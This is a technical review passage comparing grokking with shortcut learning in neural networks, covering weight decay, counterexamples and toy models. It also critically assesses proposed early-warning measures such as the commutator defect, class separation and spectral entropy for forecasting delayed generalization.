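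Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that in grokking, the generalizing part of the network replaces the memorizing part because it is more efficient. In Chou and colleagues' summary, both parts fit the training data equally well, but the generalizing part does so with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favors it. This can't explain why a network leaves a shortcut when there are counterexamples, because the shortcut then fits the training data worse than the hard feature does. At λ = 0.9, the shortcut's loss is 0.325 and the hard feature's is nearly zero, so the gradient of the loss favors the hard feature even without weight decay.

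Kumar and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a transition from *lazy* to *rich* training. In the lazy stage, the network's internal features stay close to their random starting state and the readout does most of the fitting. In the rich stage, the features change and the network generalizes. The delay before generalization depends on how well the starting features match the labels and on the scale of the network's output, which controls how fast the features change. Chou and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and that the weights grew as the network generalized. Pressure toward smaller weights therefore explains at most some cases of grokking.

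The lazy-to-rich account is a poor fit for a parity shortcut. A network of modest width cannot represent all sparse parities with fixed features, so to learn a four-input parity as its shortcut, it must change its features before the shortcut plateau begins.

### Gradual learning before test accuracy rises

A strict version of the lazy-to-rich account also implies little hidden progress before grokking, since the features should barely change until test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues tested this by treating the last layer and everything before it as two separate parts.

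They used the *critical dimension* to measure how well the earlier layers separate the classes. The network's activations are projected onto randomly chosen directions, and the critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which a linear boundary can still separate two classes half the time. A lower value is better, because well-organized classes can be separated using only a few random directions. Computing it requires the labels but no knowledge of the rule.

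They tracked this number on modular addition, parity and composing permutations of five objects, using both simple networks and transformers. It fell gradually throughout training. They defined the start of grokking as the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its final level (or 60% accuracy for parity). Between 5% and 50% of the total fall on test examples came before that point, compared with 20% to 80% on training examples. The test figures are better evidence of hidden progress, because memorizing the training examples also makes them easier to separate. The amount of hidden progress depends heavily on the task and the network, and at the low end of the test range nearly all of the improvement came after grokking had begun.

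Chou and colleagues also argue that the readout learns faster than the earlier layers and becomes biased toward the training set. Their evidence is an alignment score, which is high when examples with the same label have more similar activations than examples with different labels. In an idealized setting, a higher score means a new readout would start to reduce its loss faster. The score was much higher on training examples than on test examples during the wait, and the gap closed as the network grokked.

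The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok, but most of those runs also had more training data, which would narrow the gap anyway. The modular addition transformers are a better controlled comparison, because both versions had 3,797 examples and differed only in output scale, learning rate and the initial weights that follow from that scale.

The alignment score depends only on activations and labels, not on the readout's weights, so a gap in the score between training and test examples shows that the earlier layers organize the training examples better. This is consistent with a readout that learns mainly from the training set's peculiarities, but it also means some of the memorization happens before the readout.

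As before grokking, a readout on a shortcut plateau can give too little weight to a useful feature. But the shortcut readout follows the wrong general feature, so a modest balanced sample can correct it. Before grokking, there is no shortcut to balance out, and a new readout has to find directions that work beyond the training set, which may still be weak.

### A late rise without hidden progress

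The same analysis gave a different result for handwritten digits, one of the tasks on which *Omnigrok* had induced grokking. The recipe uses only 1,000 training images and larger starting weights than normal. Chou and colleagues multiplied the normal starting weights by six and trained for 200,000 epochs. Test accuracy rose late, as in other cases of grokking, but ended at only about 80%.

Before the rise, the critical dimension increased and a new linear readout became less accurate, so the earlier layers were getting worse at separating the digits. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both the late rise and the signs of deterioration disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the unusual training setup caused the delay by damaging the network's representation and miscalibrating its readout.

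This example meets the first and last conditions for calling the two phenomena the same, because an easier solution came first and behavior changed late. It fails the middle condition because the better solution was not developing early in the wait. A curve that changes late is therefore not enough to establish hidden progress, whether the network starts from memorized answers or from a shortcut.

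Jeffares and van der Schaar say that grokking outside small algorithmic tasks generally requires inflated starting weights, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed so far. Outside constructed data, models also rarely leave a shortcut cleanly, even though they often rely on shortcuts.

### A model that groks without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob built a model simple enough to calculate how long grokking takes. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input contains a weak core feature, equal to εy for a small number ε, and d random *nuisance* numbers z that have nothing to do with the label. The network's output is

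$$f(x)=uv\,(\varepsilon y)+w\cdot z=\theta y+w\cdot z,\qquad \theta=\varepsilon uv ,$$

where u, v and w are the weights. The number θ measures how much the core feature contributes. On new data the nuisance part is pure noise, so test accuracy depends only on how θ compares with the size of w:

$$\text{test accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than x.

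In a small training set, some nuisance numbers correlate with the labels by chance, and the network can combine them to fit the labels. Let a be the list of these chance correlations and B the nuisance numbers' covariance matrix in the training set. With squared loss, no weight decay and equal starting values for u and v, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(1-\theta)\,a-Bw,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\varepsilon\,(1-\theta-a\cdot w)\,\theta .$$

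The second equation contains the small factor ε, so θ changes much more slowly than w. The nuisance weights soon settle near the values that make dw/dt zero. With n training examples and d < n, they then account for a share of about d/n of the error that the core feature has yet to correct. The core feature learns from the remaining share, ρ = 1 − d/n, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

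This is logistic growth. Starting from θ₀, the time to reach a level θ* is

$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{\theta^*(1-\theta_0)}{\theta_0(1-\theta^*)} .$$

Take 400 examples, 360 nuisance numbers, ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.1. Then ρ = 0.1 and 1/(2ερ) = 500. The nuisance weights have a size of about

$$\lVert w\rVert\approx(1-\theta)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}}=3(1-\theta).$$

For 95% test accuracy, θ has to be 1.645 times as large as this, so θ* ≈ 0.83. The predicted time is 500 × log(44.4) ≈ 1,900, or 3,800 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5.

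| Time | Core contribution θ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| start of slow phase | 0.10 | 51% |
| 550 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 1,900 | 0.83 | 95% |

Training accuracy can reach about 99.96% early on, which for 400 examples usually means no errors. The squared loss is still about 0.04 at the start of the slow phase, a tenth of what it would be if the nuisance weights had fitted nothing. This remaining error drives the growth of the core feature, but it doesn't show up in the accuracy.

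These formulas are exact only for very large data sets. At this size, the share of error left for the core feature typically varies by about a fifth between data sets, and the waiting time should vary by a similar amount. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments with 400 examples and 360 nuisance numbers, the measured times agreed with the prediction.

Test accuracy can be held back both by slow progress on the hard feature and by slow cleanup of the old solution, as it was in the modular addition transformer. At time 1,100 the network has learned half of the core feature, but noise from the nuisance weights keeps its test accuracy at 63%. The effect is stronger when d is almost as large as n. With 395 nuisance numbers, a half-learned core feature would give a test accuracy of only about 55%.

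### What the two cases share

The strongest parallel with a shortcut is the factor ρ. In the worked example, the nuisance weights leave only a tenth of the error, so the core feature grows at a tenth of its normal rate. A learned shortcut similarly multiplies the gradient on the hard feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9. In both cases, the easier solution delays the better one by removing most of the error that drives learning.

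Both factors can also reach zero. The factor for a shortcut is zero at λ = 1, when there are no counterexamples. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the factor is zero when there are at least as many nuisance numbers as examples, because the nuisance weights can then fit every label exactly. The core feature then stops growing, and test accuracy stays close to chance.

But unlike λ, ρ depends on the amount of data. With 3,600 examples instead of 400, ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the predicted time to 95% test accuracy falls from 1,900 to about 90. Early training accuracy would reach only about 76%, so there would be no grokking. At λ = 0.9, nine times as many examples would leave the shortcut just as useful but make its counterexamples harder to memorize.

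Weight decay slows the learning of the core feature in this model because it shrinks u and v as well as the nuisance weights. By the paper's formula, a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0001 would lengthen the wait in the worked example from 1,900 to about 2,500. Above about 0.00017, the network would never reach 95%. In the modular addition transformer, by contrast, less weight decay meant a longer wait.

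The difference probably depends on whether memorization leaves any error. In the worked example it leaves a tenth, which is enough to drive learning of the core feature without help from weight decay. If memorization brings the loss almost to zero, the gradient is very small, and weight decay may be the main force still changing the weights. Gning and Dohmatob's model is too simple to test this, because the core feature is already a single input. A parity network also has to learn which inputs to combine, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

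### Memorized exceptions to a shortcut

A network that memorizes the exceptions to its shortcut combines the two cases. If a fixed training set has 10,000 examples and λ = 0.99, the network has only 100 exceptions to memorize.

Errors on these counterexamples push the network toward the hard feature until it memorizes them. The network is then like one that has memorized its whole training set, and any further progress has to come from weight decay or the remaining loss. This would explain why many of Qiu and colleagues' runs on 20,000 fixed parity examples ended with a low correlation with the hard feature. Those runs had no weight decay by default, so we can't tell from them whether weight decay would have helped.

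Weight decay may do little to make a network leave a shortcut. If Varma and colleagues are right, weight decay favors the general solution because memorizing takes larger weights. The modular addition transformer had about 3,800 answers to memorize, and replacing them with one algorithm could make its weights much smaller. A network with a shortcut has only 100 exceptions to memorize, so replacing both the exceptions and the shortcut with a harder rule might reduce its weights little or not at all. By this reasoning, weight decay would be least likely to dislodge the strongest shortcuts, because they leave the fewest exceptions. No experiment described here has tested that directly.

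If such a network did learn the hard feature later, the change would count as both grokking and leaving a shortcut. Accuracy on a balanced test would rise from about 50% to nearly 100%, long after training accuracy had reached 100%. On ordinary held-out data, which has the same λ as the training set, accuracy would rise only from 99% to 100%, so someone watching the usual validation curve could miss the change.

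### A proposed law for both

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make the boldest case that grokking and leaving a shortcut are the same phenomenon. They propose that both happen because weight decay slowly moves a network from a solution with large weights to one with smaller weights. They conjecture that the idea also applies to abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models.

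Their law follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network fits its training data perfectly, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − δ, where δ is the weight decay per step. The sum of squared weights, V, shrinks by a share of about 2δ per step. If the shortcut solution has the value V_sc and the structured solution a smaller value V_st, the time needed to get from one to the other is about

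$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\delta}\,\log\frac{V_{\mathrm{sc}}}{V_{\mathrm{st}}} .$$

For δ = 0.0001 and a tenfold difference in V, this gives about 11,500 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

A wait of order 1/δ is plausible for grokking that depends on weight decay, and it agrees with the theorem by Boursier and colleagues. Truong and Truong report a fit with R² above 0.97 on modular arithmetic, but leave the details to a separate paper. It is less clear whether the law also holds for shortcuts.

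They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by giving each class its own border color. They trained a six-layer network for 200 epochs, keeping weight decay the same throughout and varying the share of pictures with the correct border. The table shows the network's accuracy on pictures without borders. The last column uses the shortcut calculation, extended to ten classes, to show how much gradient is left for the picture itself once a network has learned the border, relative to training with uninformative borders.

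| Share of pictures with the correct border | Accuracy without borders | Remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 74.8% | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 58.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 10.2% | 0 |

The fall in accuracy doesn't favor Truong and Truong's theory over the explanation based on counterexamples, though they count it as support. The last column predicts the same order without reference to weight decay or weight size. Final accuracies also don't show that a network first relied on the border and later stopped relying on it.

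Varying the weight decay is a better test, and the results are mixed. With 95% correct borders, the theory predicts that networks with weak weight decay keep the shortcut, while those with intermediate weight decay leave it. The six-layer network instead did better with weak weight decay, scoring 58% to 69% on pictures without borders, compared with 55% to 58% for intermediate and 26% to 44% for strong. In a larger network, ResNet18, intermediate weight decay did best, as predicted, at 69.8% compared with 60.0% for weak and 49.5% for strong. A version with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also did best with intermediate weight decay, at 78.1% compared with 73.9% for weak and 74.7% for strong.

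On these pictures, the delay did not scale with 1/δ as predicted (r = −0.43). Truong and Truong attribute this to a lack of *clean norm separation*, meaning that the size of the weights doesn't clearly distinguish the shortcut solution from the structured one. They may be right, but applying their definition requires knowing both solutions, so it is hard to predict where the scaling should hold.

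Shrinking weights were not a reliable sign that a network had left the shortcut either. Two versions of ResNet18 with different kinds of normalization lost almost the same share of their squared weights after the peak, 66% and 67%. But one scored 78.1% on pictures without borders and the other scored 50.5%.

On Waterbirds, stronger weight decay shrank the weights, as expected, but accuracy on the worst-off group stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting. There was no sign that the network had switched from using backgrounds to using birds. On the CelebA portraits, where the label was smiling and the supposed shortcut was blond hair, worst-group accuracy was highest with the weakest weight decay, at 89.1%, and was 87.0% with the strongest.

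### Where the proof breaks down

The proof depends on the training gradient being zero while the network uses the shortcut. On an ordinary shortcut plateau the gradient isn't zero, because errors on the counterexamples still push the network toward the hard feature. The proof leaves out this gradient, which lets networks leave a shortcut without weight decay.

A shortcut alone can fit all the training data only when there are no counterexamples. Truong and Truong tested this condition by training a network on images with perfectly predictive borders. When tested without the borders, the network scored 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. It therefore showed no sign of leaving the shortcut, even though this border experiment best matched the proof's assumption. Training might have been too short, or the solution based on the picture might not have had smaller weights than the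 shortcut.

Even with a zero gradient, the calculation only shows how long the weights take to shrink, not that the network changes its rule. In a ReLU network without offsets, for example, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but none of the answers, so a network that classifies by the border still does so after its weights shrink by the same factor. Something else has to make it use the picture, such as the gradient that returns when its outputs become too small to fit the labels.

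The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has larger weights. The shortcut has larger weights in the paper's definition and law, but smaller weights in its explanation of why training reaches the shortcut first and in its discussion of language models. If the shortcut did have smaller weights, the logarithm in the law would be negative, and weight decay would favor the shortcut over the structured solution.

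## Whether a progress measure can forecast the shift

Most evidence for hidden progress comes from finished runs, where researchers already knew when the network's behavior had changed. Suppose a network is at step 5,000 of a flat curve and will shift at step 9,000. *Explaining* the shift means working out afterwards what had been growing, and can use facts not available at step 5,000, such as which frequencies the network ended up using. *Detecting* hidden progress means showing at step 5,000 that the hard feature has begun to grow. *Forecasting* the shift means stating at step 5,000 how likely it is to happen before some deadline, and between which steps it is expected.

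A detector fails if it signals a shift in runs that never have one. A forecaster can also fail by predicting the wrong time for the shift or giving too narrow a range. If it gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten of them should contain the true time, so testing it takes many runs.

### Two readings and a growth law

Forecasting is easy in the simplified parity network with four relevant inputs. As the relevant weight w grows, 1/w² falls in a straight line and reaches zero when training ends. If 1/w² is 0.8 at time 0.1 and 0.6 at time 0.2, it is falling by 0.2 every 0.1 units of time, so training will end at time 0.5. At the second reading, accuracy is still within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 50%.

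The same two readings give very different dates under other growth laws. The table shows when each law predicts w will reach 5, the point where accuracy passes 51%.

| Assumed growth of w | Predicted time |
|---|---|
| 1/w² falls in a straight line (correct) | 0.48 |
| w grows by a constant percentage | 1.14 |
| w grows by a constant amount | 2.34 |

Small measurement errors also affect the forecast. If each reading of w can be off by 1%, the prediction for the end of training can fall anywhere between about 0.46 and 0.56. The observer also has to know which four of the network's 400 weights to read. With small batches, the irrelevant weights drift randomly, and an observer who read one that happened to rise between the readings would also get a predicted date for the shift.

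### Loss oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid wasting computation on runs that never generalize. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and on multiplying permutations, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with validation accuracy at step 10,000. One of their runs took about 7,000 steps to generalize, so a forecast at step 400 would have come very early.

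The settings with strong early oscillations looked similar to the settings that generalized. But the paper compares them only in plots and gives no threshold or count of wrong predictions. High learning rates could also increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. The paper adds that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, so it is unclear what a new user should look for.

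Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalizing, which is a simpler explanation for the match. The experimenter already knows both settings, so the oscillations would be useful only if they predicted the outcome better than the settings do.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that predicts when induction heads form in a language model, using only its batch size, its context length and the statistics of word pairs in its data. The equation predicts the same time for every random seed, so it cannot explain why induction heads form earlier in one run than in another with identical settings. The paper studies this variation with forecasts for individual seeds and a preregistered test. One of its indicators, which needed no labels, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

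### Whether the order of two batches matters

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposed a measure that needs neither held-out labels nor knowledge of the solution. Take two training batches, A and B. Starting from the current weights, make one step on A and then one on B, and record the resulting weights θ_AB. Then start again and make the steps in the opposite order to get θ_BA. The *commutator defect* is

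$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert},$$

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients and η is the step size. If the gradients stay the same over such short steps, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means that the loss surface curves sharply near the current weights.

Xu tested the defect as a predictor of grokking on two tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it trains on only 50 strings of parentheses and reports how deeply nested each position is. The defect counts as a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. Xu took this rule from earlier work on modular arithmetic, so the threshold was not fitted to the new tasks. A run counts as having grokked when test accuracy stays at 98% or more for three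 checks in a row.

Xu's main result is a warning before grokking in 11 of 11 SCAN runs and 15 of 15 Dyck runs. But 12 SCAN runs grokked, and the total of 11 excludes one that gave no warning. The Dyck results list 15 runs with a warning before grokking, though Xu gives the number as 14 elsewhere. Warnings came between 200 and 112,000 steps before grokking, and in most runs they came in the first quarter of the wait.

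An early alarm does not necessarily indicate when a run will grok. Three Dyck runs with the same learning rate all set off the alarm at step 200, then grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Step 200 is about as early as the alarm could go off, since Xu measured the defect every 100 steps and used the first three measurements as the baseline. At a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) grokked last, at step 44,000, while a run with an alarm at step 13,500 grokked at step 29,000.

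Xu fitted a power law to the SCAN leads, with R² = 0.990:

$$\text{lead}=0.149\,(\text{grokking step})^{1.18}.$$

The formula is not a forecast, because its right-hand side contains the date it would need to predict. The close fit is also mostly automatic. If the alarm always comes early in training, the lead is nearly the whole wait for grokking, so the two rise together whatever the defect measures. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

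The lead depends heavily on how one dates the shift. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates it to when test accuracy first reaches 95%. That definition cuts the leads in the three Dyck runs from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800. Much of the apparent warning time therefore came after the network had first reached 95% accuracy.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. Xu reports none in six control runs without weight decay, but that count shows only that none of the runs grokked, and the alarm may still have gone off. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that never grokked, well past ten times the baseline. Even if the alarm had not gone off in any of the six controls, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% (the 95% upper limit).

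Xu also changed the training steps to test whether the curvature matters. Adding noise that raises the defect made SCAN networks grok at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in the baseline runs. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main direction of learning delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks. These results suggest that the defect is related to the cause of grokking, although the changes also affect training in other ways. Even if it is related, the defect may be a poor predictor of when grokking will happen.

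### How well the classes separate

A more direct approach is to check whether the network's activations already group new inputs by correct answer. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) takes the activations for held-out examples in the layer before the readout, and divides the average squared distance between class centers by the average squared spread within a class. The method raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

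In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm went off 950 ± 250 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with leads from 500 to 1,300 steps. An alarm based on total weight norm went off about 450 steps after accuracy passed 95%. Golwala chose the thresholds on a single trial seed and kept them fixed. This is better than choosing them on the test runs, but the trial run came from the same kind of experiment.

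The alarm's lead over the shift shrank as the training data grew. The alarm came 3,400 steps early with 20% of all pairs used for training, and 500 steps early with 30%. With 40% it came 500 steps late, and with 50% it coincided with the shift. Each of these figures comes from one run. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, the alarm came 14,800 steps early, but weight norm also gave a warning, 12,600 steps early.

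The measure needs held-out labels, and anyone who has those can watch held-out loss and accuracy instead. Golwala tested stopping training 200 steps after the alarm. Accuracy at that point was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99% in the five runs, compared with about 1% for guessing. An ordinary accuracy curve would therefore have shown the start of the shift at about the same time as the alarm did. Accuracy took between 200 and 2,000 steps after the alarm to reach 95%, so the alarm did not predict well when the shift would end.

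Every run that Golwala left undisturbed went on to generalize, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In one set of runs, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth after the alarm went off, and two of three networks failed to generalize within 20,000 steps. A forecast made at the alarm would have been wrong for those two, because any such forecast depends on the training settings staying the same.

### Entropy and the date of grokking

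Only one of these studies gives an explicit formula for the time remaining. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's activations vary over all directions. If a share p_k of the variance lies in direction k, out of d directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k .$$

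The measure is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one. It needs no labels and works on training inputs.

They trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. In every run, entropy fell by more than 0.05 within a span of 1,000 steps before the network grokked. This drop came an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. They also report that every run crosses a critical level of 0.609 before it generalizes. But 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one grokked before its entropy had fallen to the critical level. In a replication with five seeds, three networks grokked while their entropy was still above 0.609.

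Their formula for the remaining steps is

$$\Delta T\approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 steps. The fit has an R² of 0.543, and the recommended 95% range is about ±6,000 steps, so the range at 0.70 includes zero steps. At 0.78, roughly the entropy at initialization, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average wait of 14,360, so early in training it provides little more information than the average.

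The paper also reports much better figures, an average error of about 4% and a warning 12,370 steps ahead. The 4% is the error in the predicted time of grokking at the last step before it happens, when predicting "now" would have almost no error. The 12,370 steps are counted from the first prediction within 20% of the true time, which nobody can recognize during the run. In the five-seed replication, guessing the median time of the other four runs would have come within 20% for three of the five runs, from the first step and without measuring anything.

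Truong and colleagues compared entropy with six other predictors, including weight norm, which explained only 7% of the variance in the time remaining. They left out elapsed steps and test loss, the two obvious alternatives.

The warning was less reliable in other settings. When networks learned to compose permutations, entropy dropped before grokking in only five of ten runs, perhaps because these networks grokked too quickly for a 1,000-step window. In a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention), entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Falling entropy is therefore a sign that the activations have become concentrated, though not necessarily on anything useful.

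### An alarm in every run

A measure that separates networks that grok from those that don't in one set of runs can fail to do so in the next. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 71, 15 with weight decay and 15 controls without it. One measure tracked how far the similarities between a network's responses to different inputs departed from a uniform pattern. It crossed a threshold of 0.075 in all 15 networks that grokked, typically 84 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%, and in none of the controls.

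Xu then varied the modulus and the amount of training data in 60 further runs. The alarm went off in all 60, at around epoch 11 to 25, including those that failed to generalize. With ReLU neurons it went off at the start of training. The alarm showed that the network had begun to change its internal features, which also happens in failed runs, so it was not a reliable warning of grokking.

Another detector in the same study, which compares the second and third strongest directions of recent weight updates, also separated the 15 successes from the 15 controls perfectly. But it went off about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it confirms grokking instead of predicting it. It never went off in ReLU networks that grokked, and with a shorter averaging window it went off in all three controls that Xu tested.

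*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested its detector on new seeds, five of which grokked and 12 of which did not. A low threshold caught all five, with a lead of 1,774 steps, but also gave a false alarm in 11 of the 12 runs that did not grok. Only 31% of its alarms were correct, compared with 29% for predicting that every run would grok. A high threshold reduced the false alarms to three but caught only two of the five. With so few runs, the detection and false-alarm rates are imprecise, but reporting both shows the trade-off between them.

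| Measure | Lead in runs that generalized | Choice of threshold | Runs that never generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss oscillations | forecast at step 400 | none | no count of errors |
| Commutator defect | 200 to 112,000 steps | from earlier arithmetic runs | alarms not counted |
| Class separation | 950 ± 250 steps on the main task | from one trial seed | none without interference |
| Drop in entropy | 1,020 steps on average | fixed drop of 0.05 | entropy also collapsed |
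| Departure from uniform similarity | 84 epochs | separates one set of 30 runs | alarm in every failed run of a wider test |
| Distributional spectral detector, low threshold | 1,774 steps | five times the baseline | alarm in 11 of 12 |

Comparing these measures with plain test loss would be a useful check on all of their leads. In their grokking runs, Notsawo and colleagues saw validation loss fall, rise and then drop quickly as the network generalized. Loss can improve before accuracy because it falls as the model gives the correct answer more probability, even before that answer becomes the model's top choice. A measure that changes 1,000 steps before accuracy reaches 95% may therefore not change before test loss at all.

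### Weight norm and the length of the wait

A quantity can control how long grokking takes without indicating when it will happen. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition and first let them grok freely. For a given task and weight decay, the networks grokked at nearly the same total weight norm. The researchers then repeated the runs, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

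| Norm, relative to its value in free grokking | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, raising the norm by a tenth of its natural value roughly doubled the wait, so the norm has a causal effect on timing in these networks. But in each controlled run, once the researchers fixed the norm, it stayed constant until the network grokked. The norm therefore predicts which run will take longer, but something else inside the network must be changing during the wait.

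In a free run, the norm does fall, so someone could extrapolate when it will reach the value at which earlier runs grokked. That value barely depended on the learning rate, even though the learning rate changed the waiting time sevenfold. It did depend on the modulus and the weight decay, so the method would need previous runs on the same task. On sparse parity, the norm at grokking also shifted with the amount of training data. The method would fail in networks with layer normalization, which rescales activations and breaks the connection between total weight norm and the network's outputs.

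In Golwala's test, the weight norm alarm required the norm to fall to 75% of its earlier value, which happened 450 steps after the shift. That threshold was too low to give a warning, but given these results, the norm may have started falling well before the shift.

In the controlled runs with the norm at 1.30 times its natural value and the lowest learning rate, no network grokked in the first 20,000 steps, and the researchers at first concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 networks had grokked. In a small attention model, a run that seemed stuck at 30,000 steps grokked at around 74,000. An apparent false alarm may therefore be an early alarm in a run that someone stopped too soon, so a fair score for a progress measure needs a stated deadline for the shift.

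### Transitions that might have no warning

All of these methods depend on something measurable changing before the shift, which doesn't happen in every physical transition. Pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until a small ice crystal happens to form, and then it freezes quickly. The liquid's temperature and density don't indicate when this will happen. Freezing is a *first-order transition*, a jump between two distinct states, and Rubin and colleagues (2023) argued that grokking in two-layer networks resembles one.

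If the shift depends on a chance event, as in a random search for a parity, the wait is memoryless, meaning that the time already elapsed doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. Suppose the average wait is 10,000 steps. The best possible 90% range for the shift is then roughly 500 to 30,000 steps from now, and it is still that wide after 20,000 steps without a shift. A progress measure could help estimate the average wait but could not predict the step at which the shift will happen.

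Some plots of the loss surface fit this idea. Notsawo and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines through weight space and found two low points for the training loss, only one of which also had a low validation loss. The network generalized when it reached that point, after memorizing near the other. However, a barrier on a straight line between two points does not mean training has to cross it, because a network with hundreds of thousands of weights has many ways around it. Notsawo and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such plots.

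Waiting times test this more directly. If the wait were memoryless, runs would finish at very different times, and a 95% interval for the median of 16 runs would extend about 70% to either side. In the weight-norm experiments, with the norm held at its natural value, the interval was only 3,795 to 4,257 steps around a median of 4,077. Those networks also trained on the whole training set at every step, so batch noise could not have triggered the shift by chance. The parity experiments by Barak and colleagues also gave strong evidence against a memoryless wait.

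A first-order transition is also compatible with gradual change during training. A theory might show that the solution reached at the end of training changes abruptly when the amount of data passes some value. Within a single run, the weights could still move smoothly from one solution to the other, as they do in the simplified parity network before its sudden rise in accuracy.

The shift could also start with a chance change in a single neuron. An average over the network would miss that change, but a measure of the most advanced neuron might catch it. If the change took time to spread, this measure would give some warning of the wider shift, but it would not forecast when the change would start.

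Transitions on other tasks may still be memoryless. Park and colleagues studied a diffusion model whose ability to draw small blue circles seemed to appear suddenly, even when they tested for it through the activations. An easy way to check is to repeat a run from the same starting weights with different batches. If the repeats complete the transition at widely different times, no measurement at the start of training can predict precisely when it will happen.

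### What carries over to a shortcut

No one appears to have published a forecast of when a shortcut plateau will end. The warning signals described above come from grokking experiments, where the network has memorized its training set and no general shortcut competes with the hard feature. Unless they are designed to track a specific feature, most of these signals would probably respond to the shortcut.

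Class separation is an example. Suppose the network's activations encode only the color of the border, as +1 or −1. On ordinary held-out pictures with λ = 0.9, the class averages are +0.8 and −0.8. The squared distance between them is 2.56 and the variance within each class is 0.36, so the ratio is 7.1. The vehicles look well separated even though the network has learned nothing about them. On a balanced test set, both averages and the ratio are zero, so any later rise would have to come from the vehicle. Balanced data would therefore fix this measure, but building a balanced test set requires knowing the shortcut.

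Entropy could rise as the network learns the vehicle, whereas it collapses before grokking. If the activations vary only with the border, they lie along one direction and the entropy is zero. If the vehicle then adds another direction of equal strength, the entropy in a layer of 128 neurons rises to 0.14. Real activations contain more than two features, so the entropy could rise or fall.

Extrapolation would also need readings from the plateau itself, because progress slows once the network has learned the shortcut. In the simplified parity network, 1/w² initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit of time. Once the network has learned a shortcut with λ = 0.9, the weaker gradient should reduce this rate to 0.72. If the network finishes learning the shortcut at time 0.1, readings at times 0.05 and 0.1 would predict that training ends at time 0.5, but it would actually end at about 1.2, ignoring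 the recovery of the gradient near the end.

During a shortcut plateau, unlike in grokking, the loss is still informative. It can fall well below the lowest loss the shortcut alone can achieve before any answers on counterexamples change. At λ = 0.9, averaging the loss over about 17,000 new examples (270 batches of 64) is enough to detect a fall of 0.01 at two standard errors. An internal measure is useful only if it signals the shift earlier than the loss, which is a much simpler measure, or predicts its timing more accurately.

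### A test on shortcut data

Parity data would allow a fair test, because the experimenter can set the difficulty of both features and knows which inputs each one uses. The researchers would develop a measure on one set of runs and fix everything about it, including the threshold, the averaging window and the formula for the date of the shift. They would then apply it unchanged to new seeds, parity lengths and values of λ.

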